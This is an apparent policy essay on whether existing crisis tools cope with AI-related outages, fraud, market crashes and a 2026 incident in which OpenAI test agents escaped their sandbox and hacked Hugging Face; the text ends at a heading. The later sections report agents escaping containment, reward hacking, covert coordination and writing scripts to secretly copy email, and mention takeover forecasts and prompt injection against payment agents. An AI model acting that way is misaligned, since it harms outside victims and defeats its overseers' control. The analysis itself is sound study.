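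Microsoft's email outage lasted almost 24 hours from the afternoon of 12 November, UTC. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage* describes three conditions that combined to cause it. A repair first installed in July contained a hidden defect, a routine transfer of traffic from Teams increased the load, and about 14% of the servers in the affected gateway were offline for an unrelated reason. As servers failed, Microsoft's systems sent their work to the remaining ones, which then failed too. Over 80% of the gateway was unresponsive in less than two hours. The barriers meant to stop trouble spreading between parts of the network did not hold.

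Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and said that neither AI nor agents had caused the failure. Its engineers struggled mainly with diagnosis. Daily Maverick's *Microsoft scrambles as Outlook inbox goes dark* (2026) recounts that they first suspected overload, then the automated health checks. The article adds that they announced a gradual recovery before finding that restored servers could fail again once traffic returned. The normal rollback tools could not quickly undo a change made months before. The engineers wrote an update, restarted the servers in groups and let traffic back gradually. No email was lost, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

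On 16 November, JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble reaching their accounts, and payments through Zelle, an American bank-transfer network, arrived late. The bank blamed a bug in its own software. Gazeta News' *Ciberataque atinge plataforma usada por CNN e BBC* (2026) notes that Zelle's network kept working and that complaints were back to their usual level by the next morning. Within minutes, officials from the Treasury and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, were calling banks to check that the problem was contained and was not a cyber incident, a source told Reuters in a report carried by The Business Times, *JPMorgan, Visa, Mastercard say third-party vendors targeted in cyberattack*. The officials did not need to know anything about AI to make these checks.

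JPMorgan disclosed a separate breach on 19 November. Attackers had reached marketing data held by outside suppliers, including some customers' names and email addresses. The bank said it would contact the people affected and that it saw no connection with the earlier outage. No evidence has emerged that AI was involved in either incident.

The attack on Optimizely, which sells software for testing changes to websites, also took place on 16 November. Intruders added malicious code to a script that customers' websites load automatically. For about 19 hours, visitors to the sites of 178 organisations, including the BBC, CNN and Zoom, could receive code that tried to steal card details, redirect cryptocurrency payments or break into older iPhones. Mynavi News' *BBCやZoomなど178組織のWebサイトで不正コード配信、閲覧者に被害の恐れ* (2026) explains that the sites' owners would have struggled to notice because the code came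 from the supplier's normal delivery network. Scott Helme, an outside researcher, found the code. Optimizely then fixed the flaw, removed the code and notified all its customers. No evidence has emerged that the attackers used AI.

Giving browsers a strict list of the code a page may run is an ordinary precaution that would have helped more sites. According to IT-Administrator's *Optimizely-Hack* (2026), only 24 of the affected organisations that Helme examined had rules that blocked the attack, and 68 did not. The attackers received only about $7,000 in their wallets, but Helme could not determine how many cards or phones they had compromised.

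Other failures in the same week included a nationwide halt to flight departures in the United States lasting more than four hours and an outage on a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA). Only the NSA outage has a plausible connection to AI. Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said repairs following the PHP alert had prevented some systems from restarting properly. If he is right, AI contributed to the outage indirectly. It helped people find dangerous flaws, and the hurry to repair them caused restart problems of a kind familiar to IT departments.

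The cluster looked more alarming than the longer record. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports nearly 6 million American complaints to the outage-tracking site Downdetector in the seven days to 16 November, the most in any week for a year. But Downdetector had recorded three major outages in the previous 30 days, fewer than the typical five. Complaints also measure how many people noticed a problem, not how much harm it did.

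Most of these events were not AI shocks, so they are weak evidence for the premise that most AI shocks will be of familiar kinds. The Binance theft and the PHP emergency fit that premise, but they cannot show what future shocks will be like, particularly since Binance needed several days to establish that an AI tool had played any part. They do show that a response can start before responders know whether AI was involved.

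### The American plan for a "black" attack

The United States takes this effects-first approach in its *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2024), which dates from 2016 and for which CISA published a draft update in December 2024. The plan grades incidents by colour, from white for a minor or unconfirmed event to black for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or people's lives. Press reports in November 2026 about American preparations for a "black" cyberattack, such as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek account of a Newsweek story, concern this existing plan, which was not written specifically for AI.

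The colours depend on consequences, so an attack by AI agents that closed forty hospitals would receive the same grade as an equally damaging attack by a human gang. According to Nextgov's *CISA issues updated draft of national cyber incident response plan* (2024), the draft divides the response into helping victims protect and repair their systems, pursuing the attackers, supplying intelligence, and the victims' own efforts. An AI-enabled attack would require all four.

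The plan has two weaknesses here. CISA says the plan is not a step-by-step manual, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Unveils New National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, so the instructions for stopping an agent would have to come from elsewhere. The full national response also begins only when officials classify an incident as "significant", which SecurityWeek equates with the third of the five levels above white. *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland*, a US Army War College article, examines three past incidents. Two of them had nationwide effects but never met that threshold, and this badly hampered coordination. A fast attack spread over many small victims could easily cause the same difficulty, because each victim would see only its own minor incident.

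### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

For those who think lessons from past crises apply to AI, the history of programs that find software flaws is a reason to expect existing methods to remain useful against faster attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this history in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Fuzzers feed a program large numbers of strange inputs until something breaks, while symbolic execution engines work out which inputs would send the program down each of its possible paths. Both were available to criminals but became mainly defensive tools, partly because organisations that defend software paid for much of their development. Narayanan and Kapoor see language models as an improvement on these tools and doubt that the improvement justifies extraordinary government action.

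The PHP flaws are a recent test of this argument, and the early response went well for defenders, who used AI to find the flaws first and had time to write a fix. OpenAI says it spent about two months working with PHP's developers, security companies and government agencies to prepare repairs before the public announcement. OpenAI sells the models involved and has an interest in presenting the episode as a success, but the security company Wiz also found and reported both flaws independently.

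The advantage shrank quickly after that. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions later. CISA gave federal agencies until 29 October to install the patches. *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) reports that by 27 October, CISA and security researchers had confirmed that some attacks had succeeded. Jones also notes that the security community had come under scrutiny because the harm was slow to follow its warnings, so the many attempts did not immediately lead to many break-ins.

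Fuzzers also differ from current AI in that somebody still has to turn the faults they find into a working attack, whereas an AI agent can do much of that work itself. A published repair can help attackers, who can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw. Google reported in November 2026 that criminals were using AI to study repairs in this way. Every organisation that has not yet installed the repair is exposed, and hospitals often have to check that a repair will not stop a medical device from working before they can install it.

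The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found in May 2026 that the newest models were doing better on its cyber tasks than the earlier trend predicted. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it also used measurements by the research organisation METR to estimate that the length of software tasks that models complete 80% of the time was doubling about every four months. At that rate, models would handle tasks eight times as long within a year, while many public bodies need more than a year to replace an old computer system.

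Such tests are weak evidence of how well a model would do against an alert security team, and defenders can use the same models. The findings still weaken the historical argument, which depends on defenders having had time to adopt the earlier tools. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI-assisted security testing for the under-defended bodies they name, and they want rewards for reporting flaws to cover more than tech companies' products. The third premise therefore holds best where somebody has already paid for this work. A large bank may need to do little more than shorten its repair deadlines, while a small hospital that has never tested its defences has no working plan to speed up.

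### When everyone depends on the same model

Playbooks usually assume that someone unaffected by the crisis can help. That might not be true if an AI model failed, because a hospital's referral system, the contractor that repairs its network and the agency that coordinates the national response could all be using the same model and lose it at once.

The Outlook outage was a mild example. It disabled a Microsoft security feature that checks whether links are dangerous, along with tools that prevent leaks of confidential data. Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026) reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's services for reading users' Microsoft email also failed. Those AI products failed because they depended on Microsoft, but security can also depend on AI as more security teams use it to watch their networks. Binance responded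 to the theft it suffered partly by expanding its use of AI to detect unusual behaviour.

The usual reply is that software monoculture, in which many organisations run the same program, has been a known problem since the Windows worms of the 2000s and has established remedies. Organisations can buy from more than one supplier, release updates to a few machines at a time, and keep a backup means of communication that shares no parts with the main one. Some of these remedies worked during the Outlook outage of November 2026. Landes's *Microsoft Outlook Went Down Across 74 Countries* relays Associated Press reports that Japan's government turned to secure telephones and that British police directed the public to emergency telephone lines. Microsoft plans to divide its network so that a failure affects fewer customers.

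The reply is right about communication, but less convincing about updates. The obvious lesson of July 2024 was to release updates in stages, which catches a file that crashes machines immediately. Microsoft did roll out its July repair over several weeks, but the defect caused no visible trouble for more than three months. Tests missed it because they used different traffic patterns and less powerful machines. An AI model could similarly have a fault that appears only when users ask it something its testers had not tried.

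Using several suppliers helps if one developer withdraws its model, because a rival's model can take over, provided the rival has enough computing capacity. It offers less protection against bad answers, because developers train their models on much of the same text and the models may make some of the same mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor's remedies for dependence on a few companies are competition and open model releases, but they leave both off their no-regret list. A hospital need not wait for agreement on those remedies before it prints its emergency phone list and chooses a network-monitoring tool that does not rely on the same model as its referral system.

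## Fraud waves and market disruptions

Outages and break-ins usually come to light because something stops working, but fraud runs through systems that are working normally. The bank sends the money because an authorized person told it to. In a market crash, too, exchanges may match every order correctly while prices collapse. Banks and exchanges have spent decades building controls on payments and trades, and most of these controls work the same way whatever the reason for the transaction. Fraud and market crashes should therefore be the strongest case for the premise that crisis tools work regardless of the cause.

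### From a false email to the bank

A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or voice that imitates a real person. In January 2024 fraudsters used one to take about HK$200 million (US$26 million) from a multinational company in Hong Kong. Police did not name the victim, but *Deepfakes and online scams*, by the law firm Withers, identifies it as the London-based engineering company Arup.

The fullest official account of the fraud is the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024. The fraud began when somebody posing as the chief financial officer at the British head office emailed an employee an invitation to a video conference about confidential transactions. Fraudsters sent emails like this long before AI could write them, and they asked for secrecy then too, to stop the victim from consulting anyone.

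AI mattered at the next step, a video call on which everyone except the victim was fake, according to Kong in *'Everyone looked real'*. Police believe the fraudsters made the video beforehand from public footage and recordings of the real executive, so nobody on the call could respond to the employee. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the payment instructions through a messaging app. The deepfake served only to remove the doubts that an unexpected email about secret payments should raise.

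A call-back rule would have worked at this point. It requires staff who receive a payment instruction to ring the person who supposedly gave it, on a number from the company's own directory. The quality of the fake makes no difference, because the real finance officer answers the phone. The Macao government, which issued a warning about the case, says staff realised they had been deceived when they contacted headquarters, but by then the money had gone.

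The bank also had chances to intervene. Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) reports that the company had already made 15 transfers to five local accounts when police heard of the fraud on 29 January. A bank can hold a payment that is unusually large or goes to a new recipient while it checks with the customer, and British banks have been able to delay suspicious payments by up to 72 hours since October 2024. Holds work less well for large companies. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, points out that businesses regularly make large genuine payments, so a fraudulent one is harder to spot.

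A hold also depends on somebody becoming suspicious, and that person need not know anything about deepfakes. In April 2025 staff at a British bank branch called the police about two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 and come back to withdraw another £15,000. The roofers had followed them to the bank and were waiting outside in a van, and police arrested two people. The branch was using the Banking Protocol, which UK Finance credits with preventing £58.8 million of losses in 2025. A customer deceived by a cloned voice would show much the same signs at the counter.

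Once the money has left, the victim's bank can ask the receiving bank to freeze and return it. The success of this request, called a recall, depends mostly on speed. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) describes a finance director who joined a Zoom call with a deepfaked chief executive on 25 March 2025 and sent over US$499,000 the next day. When the fraudsters asked for another US$1.4 million on 27 March, he became suspicious and alerted his bank, which told the police. By then most of the money had reached Hong Kong, but police there froze all of it on 28 March. The method of deception was close to the one at Arup, but the victim raised the alarm sooner, and the two police forces had agreed five months earlier to help each other with scams.

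Fraud victims recover less money when they raise the alarm later. Fintech News Singapore describes a case in which a chief executive uncovered a fraud by checking with the real chairman. Singapore's police seized US$9.7 million locally, but about US$26.5 million had already gone to Hong Kong, where the authorities froze US$11.1 million. The seized and frozen money came to about 57% of the total.

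The last control is reimbursement. Since October 2024 British banks have had to repay many victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks the account holder into making the payment. Seers reports for Reuters that no other country requires this. The rule doesn't depend on how the criminal deceived the victim. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that in the 18 months to March 2026 banks repaid £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in cases covered by the rule. They rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer had been careless. More convincing fakes should, if anything, make it harder for banks to reject claims on those grounds.

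The rule would not have helped Arup. It covers payments between British accounts made by individuals, very small businesses and charities, up to £85,000 per claim. Even if Arup had qualified, a single claim would have recovered less than half a per cent of its loss. The consumer group Which? (2026) says fraud rose sharply on international transfers and on transfers within the same bank, neither of which the rule covers.

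### When hundreds of firms are victims at once

The Arup fraud harmed one organisation, so it was not an AI shock in the sense used here. Several hundred similar frauds in the same week would be a shock, and AI agents might run them, choosing the targets, making the videos and splitting the proceeds.

Call-backs would cope well with a wave like that, since every firm makes its own. Recalls are more fragile because they depend on a few specialists. The Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI's reporting service, received almost 3,000 complaints a day in 2025. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), IC3's recovery team started 3,900 recalls that year, about eleven a day. The team froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals tried to take in those cases, or 58%. That is a good result, but it covers only the small share of frauds that looked worth pursuing, which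 victims had usually reported quickly.

Stolen money is harder to recall when criminals split it up. The FBI says that criminals who take over an account may send 50 or more payments at once to different accounts at several banks. A team that deals with eleven cases a day could not keep up with hundreds of cases like that. The method could stay the same, but banks would have to freeze money for one another automatically, and few could build a system for that during the wave.

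### What the loss figures say about AI

The FBI classed 22,364 complaints in 2025 as related to AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to IC3. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. Business email compromise, the category that best fits the Arup case, accounted for only $30 million of them, out of $3.05 billion lost to that type of fraud overall.

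These numbers are a poor guide to how much fraud AI causes. The label means only that a complaint contains a reference to AI. Somebody who lost money in a bogus "AI trading" scheme may be counted even if the criminals used no AI, while a victim who never realised that a voice was synthetic is not. The FBI says many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. Two tables also give different counts of AI-related complaints that involved cryptocurrency, 7,623 and 8,712. The email compromise figure comes from 135 complaints, so one more loss the size of Arup's would nearly double it. The label was new in 2025, so there is no earlier year to compare.

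British figures provide an indirect test, since they do not separate out fraud that used AI. If deepfaked executives were defeating companies' controls on a large scale, losses to "CEO fraud", in which a criminal poses as a senior manager, ought to be rising. UK Finance recorded 197 such cases in 2025, the fewest since its series began in 2020, and losses fell by 53% to £5.6 million. Losses to criminals impersonating the police or bank staff fell by 18%. However, a fraud like Arup's, paid from Hong Kong accounts, would not appear in these figures, and firms may be reluctant to admit to being fooled.

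The longer record does not suggest a collapse either. British APP losses were £583 million in 2021, before the public had tools like ChatGPT, and £576 million in 2025. This could mean that AI has changed little, or that banks have improved as fast as the criminals. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection and so has an interest in the answer, counted 62% more scam attempts at nine British institutions in 2025. Hong Kong's legislators had heard of a study reporting a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in a year, but according to the Hong Kong government, police there had received three cases in total. In one, a gang used face-swapping software to apply for online loans in other people's names and obtained HK$200,000.

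### Fraudsters who adapt

Critics of applying past lessons to AI shocks point out that fraudsters, unlike floods, study the controls meant to stop them. AI could let them do so much faster. A criminal with a few dozen scripts learns slowly which ones get past a bank's checks, but an AI agent could try thousands of variations and keep the ones that work. A plan written for last year's fraud would then always be out of date.

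Defenders reply that banks have always faced opponents who adapt, and designed their controls with that in mind. When British banks began sending customers one-time passcodes to confirm online purchases, for example, criminals responded by tricking people into reading out the codes. Between 2016 and 2025 the number of remote purchase frauds on British cards rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, but the average loss fell from £300 to £132, and total losses fell slightly, from £432 million to £424 million. The criminals got round the control without gaining overall, but the rise in cases meant more lost time and worry for the people affected.

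As CEO fraud has fallen, criminals seem to have moved to scams that the same tools cannot stop. UK Finance separates frauds that divert a payment meant for a genuine recipient from those in which the victim pays the intended recipient but is deceived about an investment, product or romance. Diversion frauds made up over half of APP losses in 2020 and under a quarter in 2025. Investment scams reached a record £221.5 million in 2025, up 40% in a year. Some of that rise comes from older scams, since victims can take years to realise that an investment is false.

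The tools fail against investment scams because, like Britain's influenza plan, they were designed for a different threat. British banks compare the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account, which exposes diverted payments. But an investor who means to pay the criminal's company types the right name and sees no warning. Calling the company doesn't help either, because the criminals answer the phone.

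So it matters what a control relies on. The Hong Kong government suggested asking a suspicious video caller to turn their head, and watching for oddities in the picture. That was sensible in 2024, but better software will make it useless. The government also recommended confirming requests for money by telephone, and that advice should stay useful for much longer. A criminal could defeat the check by taking over the executive's phone number, but that is a separate crime with its own difficulties.

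Controls on bank accounts are the most durable defence against fraud, because stolen money has to arrive somewhere. In March 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze an account that had received over $1.3 million from a Missouri home buyer. In April a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account after a different fraud. The receiving bank recognised the account and queried the payment, and the city's bank recalled it. The check worked regardless of whether AI had written the emails used in either fraud. Account controls work less well once criminals have converted the money into cryptocurrency, and at least $659 million of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures involved cryptocurrency in some way.

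The reply is therefore right about controls on payments and accounts, but weaker about controls that rely on people recognising a fake. It also assumes that a person makes the payment. If a company lets an AI agent pay its invoices, a criminal may be able to mislead the agent with text hidden in a document. The call-back then has to be a rule in the payment software, because no employee will be there to question the request.

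### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Market disruptions put more pressure on the people in charge, because prices can collapse before anyone understands what is happening. Regulators have studied the flash crash of 6 May 2010 more than any other case. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this crash, which predates today's AI.

At 2.32 that afternoon, with markets already nervous about Greek debt, an investment company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts, which are agreements to buy or sell later at a set price, let investors bet on the whole index. The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. Investigators from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission found that high-speed traders bought some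 of the contracts and then began trading them rapidly with each other. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

The contracts lost more than 5% between 2.41 and 2.45. Then the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic safeguard, designed to act when the next orders would otherwise push prices too far at once, stopped trading in them for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover.

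Shares of individual companies had no such protection. Many automated traders stopped trading because prices might be wrong, and the remaining orders included token bids that nobody had expected to be filled. Some shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for a cent. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, about 9%, but it had recovered most of the loss by three o'clock. Exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels.

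The market-wide trading halt, which exchanges had adopted after the crash of October 1987, did not trigger in 2010. Its lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, and the fall stopped just short of that. After 2:30 p.m., even a 10% fall would not have halted trading. So one old tool worked and this one did not, because its designers had in mind a crash that took most of a day.

Investigators took nearly five months to publish an explanation, and people still dispute it. In 2015 American prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash with large orders he never meant to execute. The five-second pause did not require anyone to know the cause.

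### The halts that followed

Regulators and exchanges introduced trading pauses for single shares within weeks of the crash. The permanent rules began to take effect in April 2013.

| What stops | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| The whole US stock market | The S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close | 15 minutes |
| The whole US stock market | The fall reaches 13% | 15 minutes |
| The whole US stock market | The fall reaches 20% | Rest of the day |
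| One large company's shares | The price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band, normally 5% either side of its average over the past five minutes | 5 minutes |

The 7% and 13% halts do not apply after 3.25 in the afternoon. For smaller companies the band is wider.

The market-wide halts had their first real use in March 2020, as investors reacted to COVID-19. The S&P 500 fell 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes. On 16 March the halt came about a second after the market opened. The index's fall never reached the 13% threshold. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended and had not made investors rush to sell before trading stopped. The group was partly judging its own members' system, but markets reopened in an orderly way on all four days, which supports its conclusion.

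The halts did not end the panic. The index closed 9.5% down on 12 March and 12% down on 16 March, well below the levels at which trading had paused. Prices reached their lowest point on 23 March, when the Federal Reserve promised to buy as many government bonds as it took to keep markets working. Halts give people time to respond, and in 2020 the useful response came from the central bank.

On 24 August 2015, share prices fell sharply at the opening after bad news from China, and the new trading halts for single shares made the disruption worse. They were triggered almost 1,300 times that day, for 471 shares and funds. Exchange-traded funds were affected most. Such a fund holds a collection of shares but trades like a single share, and its price stays close to the value of its holdings because professional traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning many of the underlying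 shares had not opened or were halted, so the traders could not work out what the funds were worth, and many withdrew. One large fund that follows the S&P 500 fell by about a quarter, although the index itself never fell much more than 5%. Some halts even stopped prices from recovering, because a rapid rise triggers a halt just as a fall does.

Exchanges later changed how they set the bands at the opening and how paused shares reopen. The tool works for one share at a time but failed when it acted on hundreds of connected ones, a problem nobody had found beforehand.

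China had a worse experience with trading halts. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and a closure for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the first trading day of the year. Three days later it closed for the day in under half an hour, as investors hurried to sell before the market reached the second limit, and regulators abandoned the system that night.

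### AI trading, herding and speed

AI could change market disruptions in two main ways. It could produce false news that moves prices. In May 2023, an apparently AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon pushed the S&P 500 down by about 0.3% for a few minutes. AI could also do the trading, where the usual fear is herding, in which many traders act alike at the same moment because their systems are similar.

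In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, warned in a paper on AI that firms using similar models could take similar positions and then behave alike under stress, amplifying a shock. The committee also raised the possibility that a trading model might learn that it makes more money in turbulent markets and act in ways that make turbulence more likely, without its managers' intent or knowledge.

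In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies, also warned that reliance on the same few models and suppliers could lead to herd-like behaviour. Its report was mainly about measurement, and found that authorities were at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI and lacked consistent data. Both bodies were describing a risk that had not yet materialised. In January 2026 the British parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority for a wait-and-see approach, and asked for stress tests built around an AI-driven market shock.

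Existing tools are fairly well suited to herding. Investors herded in 1987 and 2020 without AI, and a halt responds to falling prices no matter how many models are selling. The second warning is harder to address with a halt. Thresholds are public, so a model that had learned to profit from turbulence could sell as the index approached a 7% drop, much as human investors did in China. Regulators would again face an opponent that adapts, and although market supervisors prosecute manipulation, they have less practice with such opponents than fraud teams do.

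The more common objection is that AI systems could start, spread and worsen a crisis in seconds, too fast for a plan that depends on a committee. The flash crash partly supports this, since no regulator could have convened a meeting between 2.41 and 2.45. The strongest reply is that the five-second pause needed no meeting. People can set the threshold for a pause years in advance and leave a machine to apply it, so a faster crisis would trigger the pause sooner.

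Trading pauses have limits. People have to choose the right threshold for triggering one, and the market-wide threshold in 2010 was wrong. Someone must also know what to do when the pause ends. Fifteen minutes may be enough for traders to check the news or find more cash, but that is little time to work out why dozens of AI models are all selling, and the models will keep recalculating during the pause.

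A price limit also misses harm that does not show up in prices. On 1 August 2012 a faulty software installation at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the market. The firm took about 45 minutes to stop them and lost more than $460 million. No market-wide halt applied, because the market as a whole barely moved. Regulators already required firms to have their own automatic limits, and later fined Knight because its limits were inadequate. This requirement is a good precedent for AI trading, as long as firms install and test the limits.

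### Where no such switch exists

Many places where an AI shock could spread have no equivalent of a trading halt. Currencies trade around the world through banks and private platforms, and no authority can pause them all. On 7 October 2016 the pound fell by about 9% against the dollar within minutes during Asian trading hours. The Chicago exchange paused its currency futures, but trading continued in the much larger market outside it. The Bank for International Settlements later suggested that the pause might have made matters worse by removing prices that traders elsewhere relied on.

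Cryptocurrency exchanges have no common trading halt. On 10 October 2025, as prices fell, their systems closed more than $19 billion of customers' leveraged bets without any human decision, and each forced sale pushed prices lower.

Bank deposits are a harder case still, because a bank that stops withdrawals confirms its customers' fears. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, mostly online, and the authorities closed the bank the next morning under powers they already held. AI assistants could make such a run faster if they moved their users' savings as soon as bad news appeared.

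A bank can hold a single payment or freeze a single account, and Singapore's banks let customers lock their own accounts in an emergency. But Britain's instant payment system has no published threshold at which reports of fraud slow every transfer to a new recipient, in the way that a 7% market fall halts trading in every share. Such a rule would delay wages and house purchases as well as fraudulent transfers. Somebody would have to decide beforehand how much fraud justifies that delay, and for the most part this has not been decided.

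## The 2026 attacks by AI agents under test

The thieves in the fraud cases and most of the traders in the market cases were people, even when software did much of their work. But in July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems left their test environment and, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. This is the hardest recent case for the view that existing plans can handle most AI shocks, because OpenAI had lost control of its own agents and did not know it.

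Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, call the harms from this attack and similar incidents relatively small, so the attack was a minor AI shock at most. It is more useful as a test of the response, which followed most steps of an ordinary playbook, some of them late.

### How the response went

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Step in a playbook |
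|---|---|---|
| From May | Agents exchange unauthorised messages that are visible inside OpenAI, but nobody there grasps their significance | Detection, missed |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into the live systems that run Hugging Face's services | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | Informing others |
| 19 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity inside its own systems | Detection at the source |
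| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | Decision and containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | Informing others |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, publish reports | Learning |

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* gives the dates of the break-in and of OpenAI's first alert. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) is the main source for the events of 16 and 20 July. War on the Rocks, a magazine about defence and security, describes the signs that OpenAI missed in May.

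Hugging Face responded much as it would have to any break-in. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it went to the FBI without knowing who or what had attacked it. That fits the second premise, that crisis tools work whatever the cause. But Hugging Face could only repair and protect its own systems. The agents were running on OpenAI's computers, where only OpenAI could stop them. Four days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's finding. If the agents had been attacking someone else during that time, the new victim would not have known which company to contact. OpenAI contained the agents a week after the break-in had ended, so this could protect only later victims.

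Early explanations of the attack were partly wrong. Toner wrote in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (28 July 2026) that the agents had gone to steal the answers to their test. METR concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they seemed mainly to be looking for how the test scored them. METR also found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The Foundation for American Innovation mistakenly says the truth emerged weeks later during a conference talk. OpenAI had named its models as the attackers on 21 July, and later accounts added detail.

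The public knows all this because the companies chose to tell it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that no policy then in force would have required anyone to alert the public or even a government body. METR and Redwood Research were independent, but War on the Rocks notes that OpenAI chose the period they examined and supplied most of the data. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that in September OpenAI described six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour and announced a system for publishing others. On 18 November OpenAI added a case in which an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider, though the agent never ran them.

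### The security reading

Many security practitioners blame missing precautions. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, calls the attack alarming because the industry could have predicted it. He says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the testing company Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute had all had similar incidents in the previous year or so, and that the basic measures to prevent them were not in place. He compares security inside the leading laboratories to that of a "grad student lab".

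A threat-hunting manager at the security company Forescout makes a similar case in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*. Every network engineer has seen an overlooked connection get round a firewall rule that was meant to block access. In some of Anthropic's incidents, the models' instructions told them they were working in a simulation, but a configuration error had left a route to the real internet open, so the equipment didn't enforce the boundary the instructions described. Saxe recently co-founded a security company and Forescout sells security products, so both men's employers gain if customers see old-fashioned security as the answer, but their account still fits the facts well.

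If they are right, the attack is evidence that past lessons transfer, since a familiar remedy would have worked despite the strange cause. But they are mostly talking about prevention, and a playbook is for use after prevention has failed. Saxe's account of the response is less reassuring. He says agents had already broken out inside OpenAI a couple of times before, and the company detected those escapes and thought it had fixed the problem. Then the agents reached Hugging Face. Human intruders also come back, as Binance's did after its June clean-up, and an experienced response team knows to look for their way back in. OpenAI's trouble here was therefore an ordinary failure of containment, although the intruders were its own agents.

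### The alignment reading

Many AI safety researchers see the attack as a case of misalignment. They expect worse as agents become more capable and learn to hide their reasoning.

Paul Christiano, who co-invented one of the main methods for training AI models on human feedback, gave a strong version of this argument in a series of lectures in November. The host's introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) summarises his view that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, including the agents' seizure of the computers that ran their test. Unlike in a takeover attempt, the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome or aim to take over completely. Christiano blames training. Developers reward models for high scores, so the models increasingly cheat to get them, and penalties for cheating sometimes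 teach a model to cheat more cleverly. He thinks an out-of-control swarm could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

Christiano's most important claim for crisis planners, as reported by Zvi (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, is that if developers press ahead quickly, their methods of assessing risk would probably not detect a loss of control until it was too late. A crisis plan is no use if nobody notices the crisis. The delay between May and July gives this claim some support, because the people who could have read the agents' messages did not see what they meant for two months.

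The attack itself is weaker evidence for the larger forecast, because it lacked the two things that would make a break-in a takeover. OpenAI attributes much of the behaviour to reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended route to a high score, and War on the Rocks says this explanation requires no malice or wish to rebel. Some agents declined to take part, and one described the plan as "clearly infrastructure hacking". Predicting that a swarm of agents will overthrow a government also requires a forecast of how fast capabilities will grow and how well training will work. Experts disagree about that forecast, and the logs of one July weekend can't settle it.

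In Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*, Brianna Rosen of Oxford University says that comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution or the internet gives people a false sense of security. She treats the hacking incidents as signs that AI systems are not fully under human control. Her objection applies to the normal technology view, which relies on comparisons with earlier technologies, but not to a hospital's emergency plan, which does not depend on them.

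### Narayanan and Kapoor change their minds

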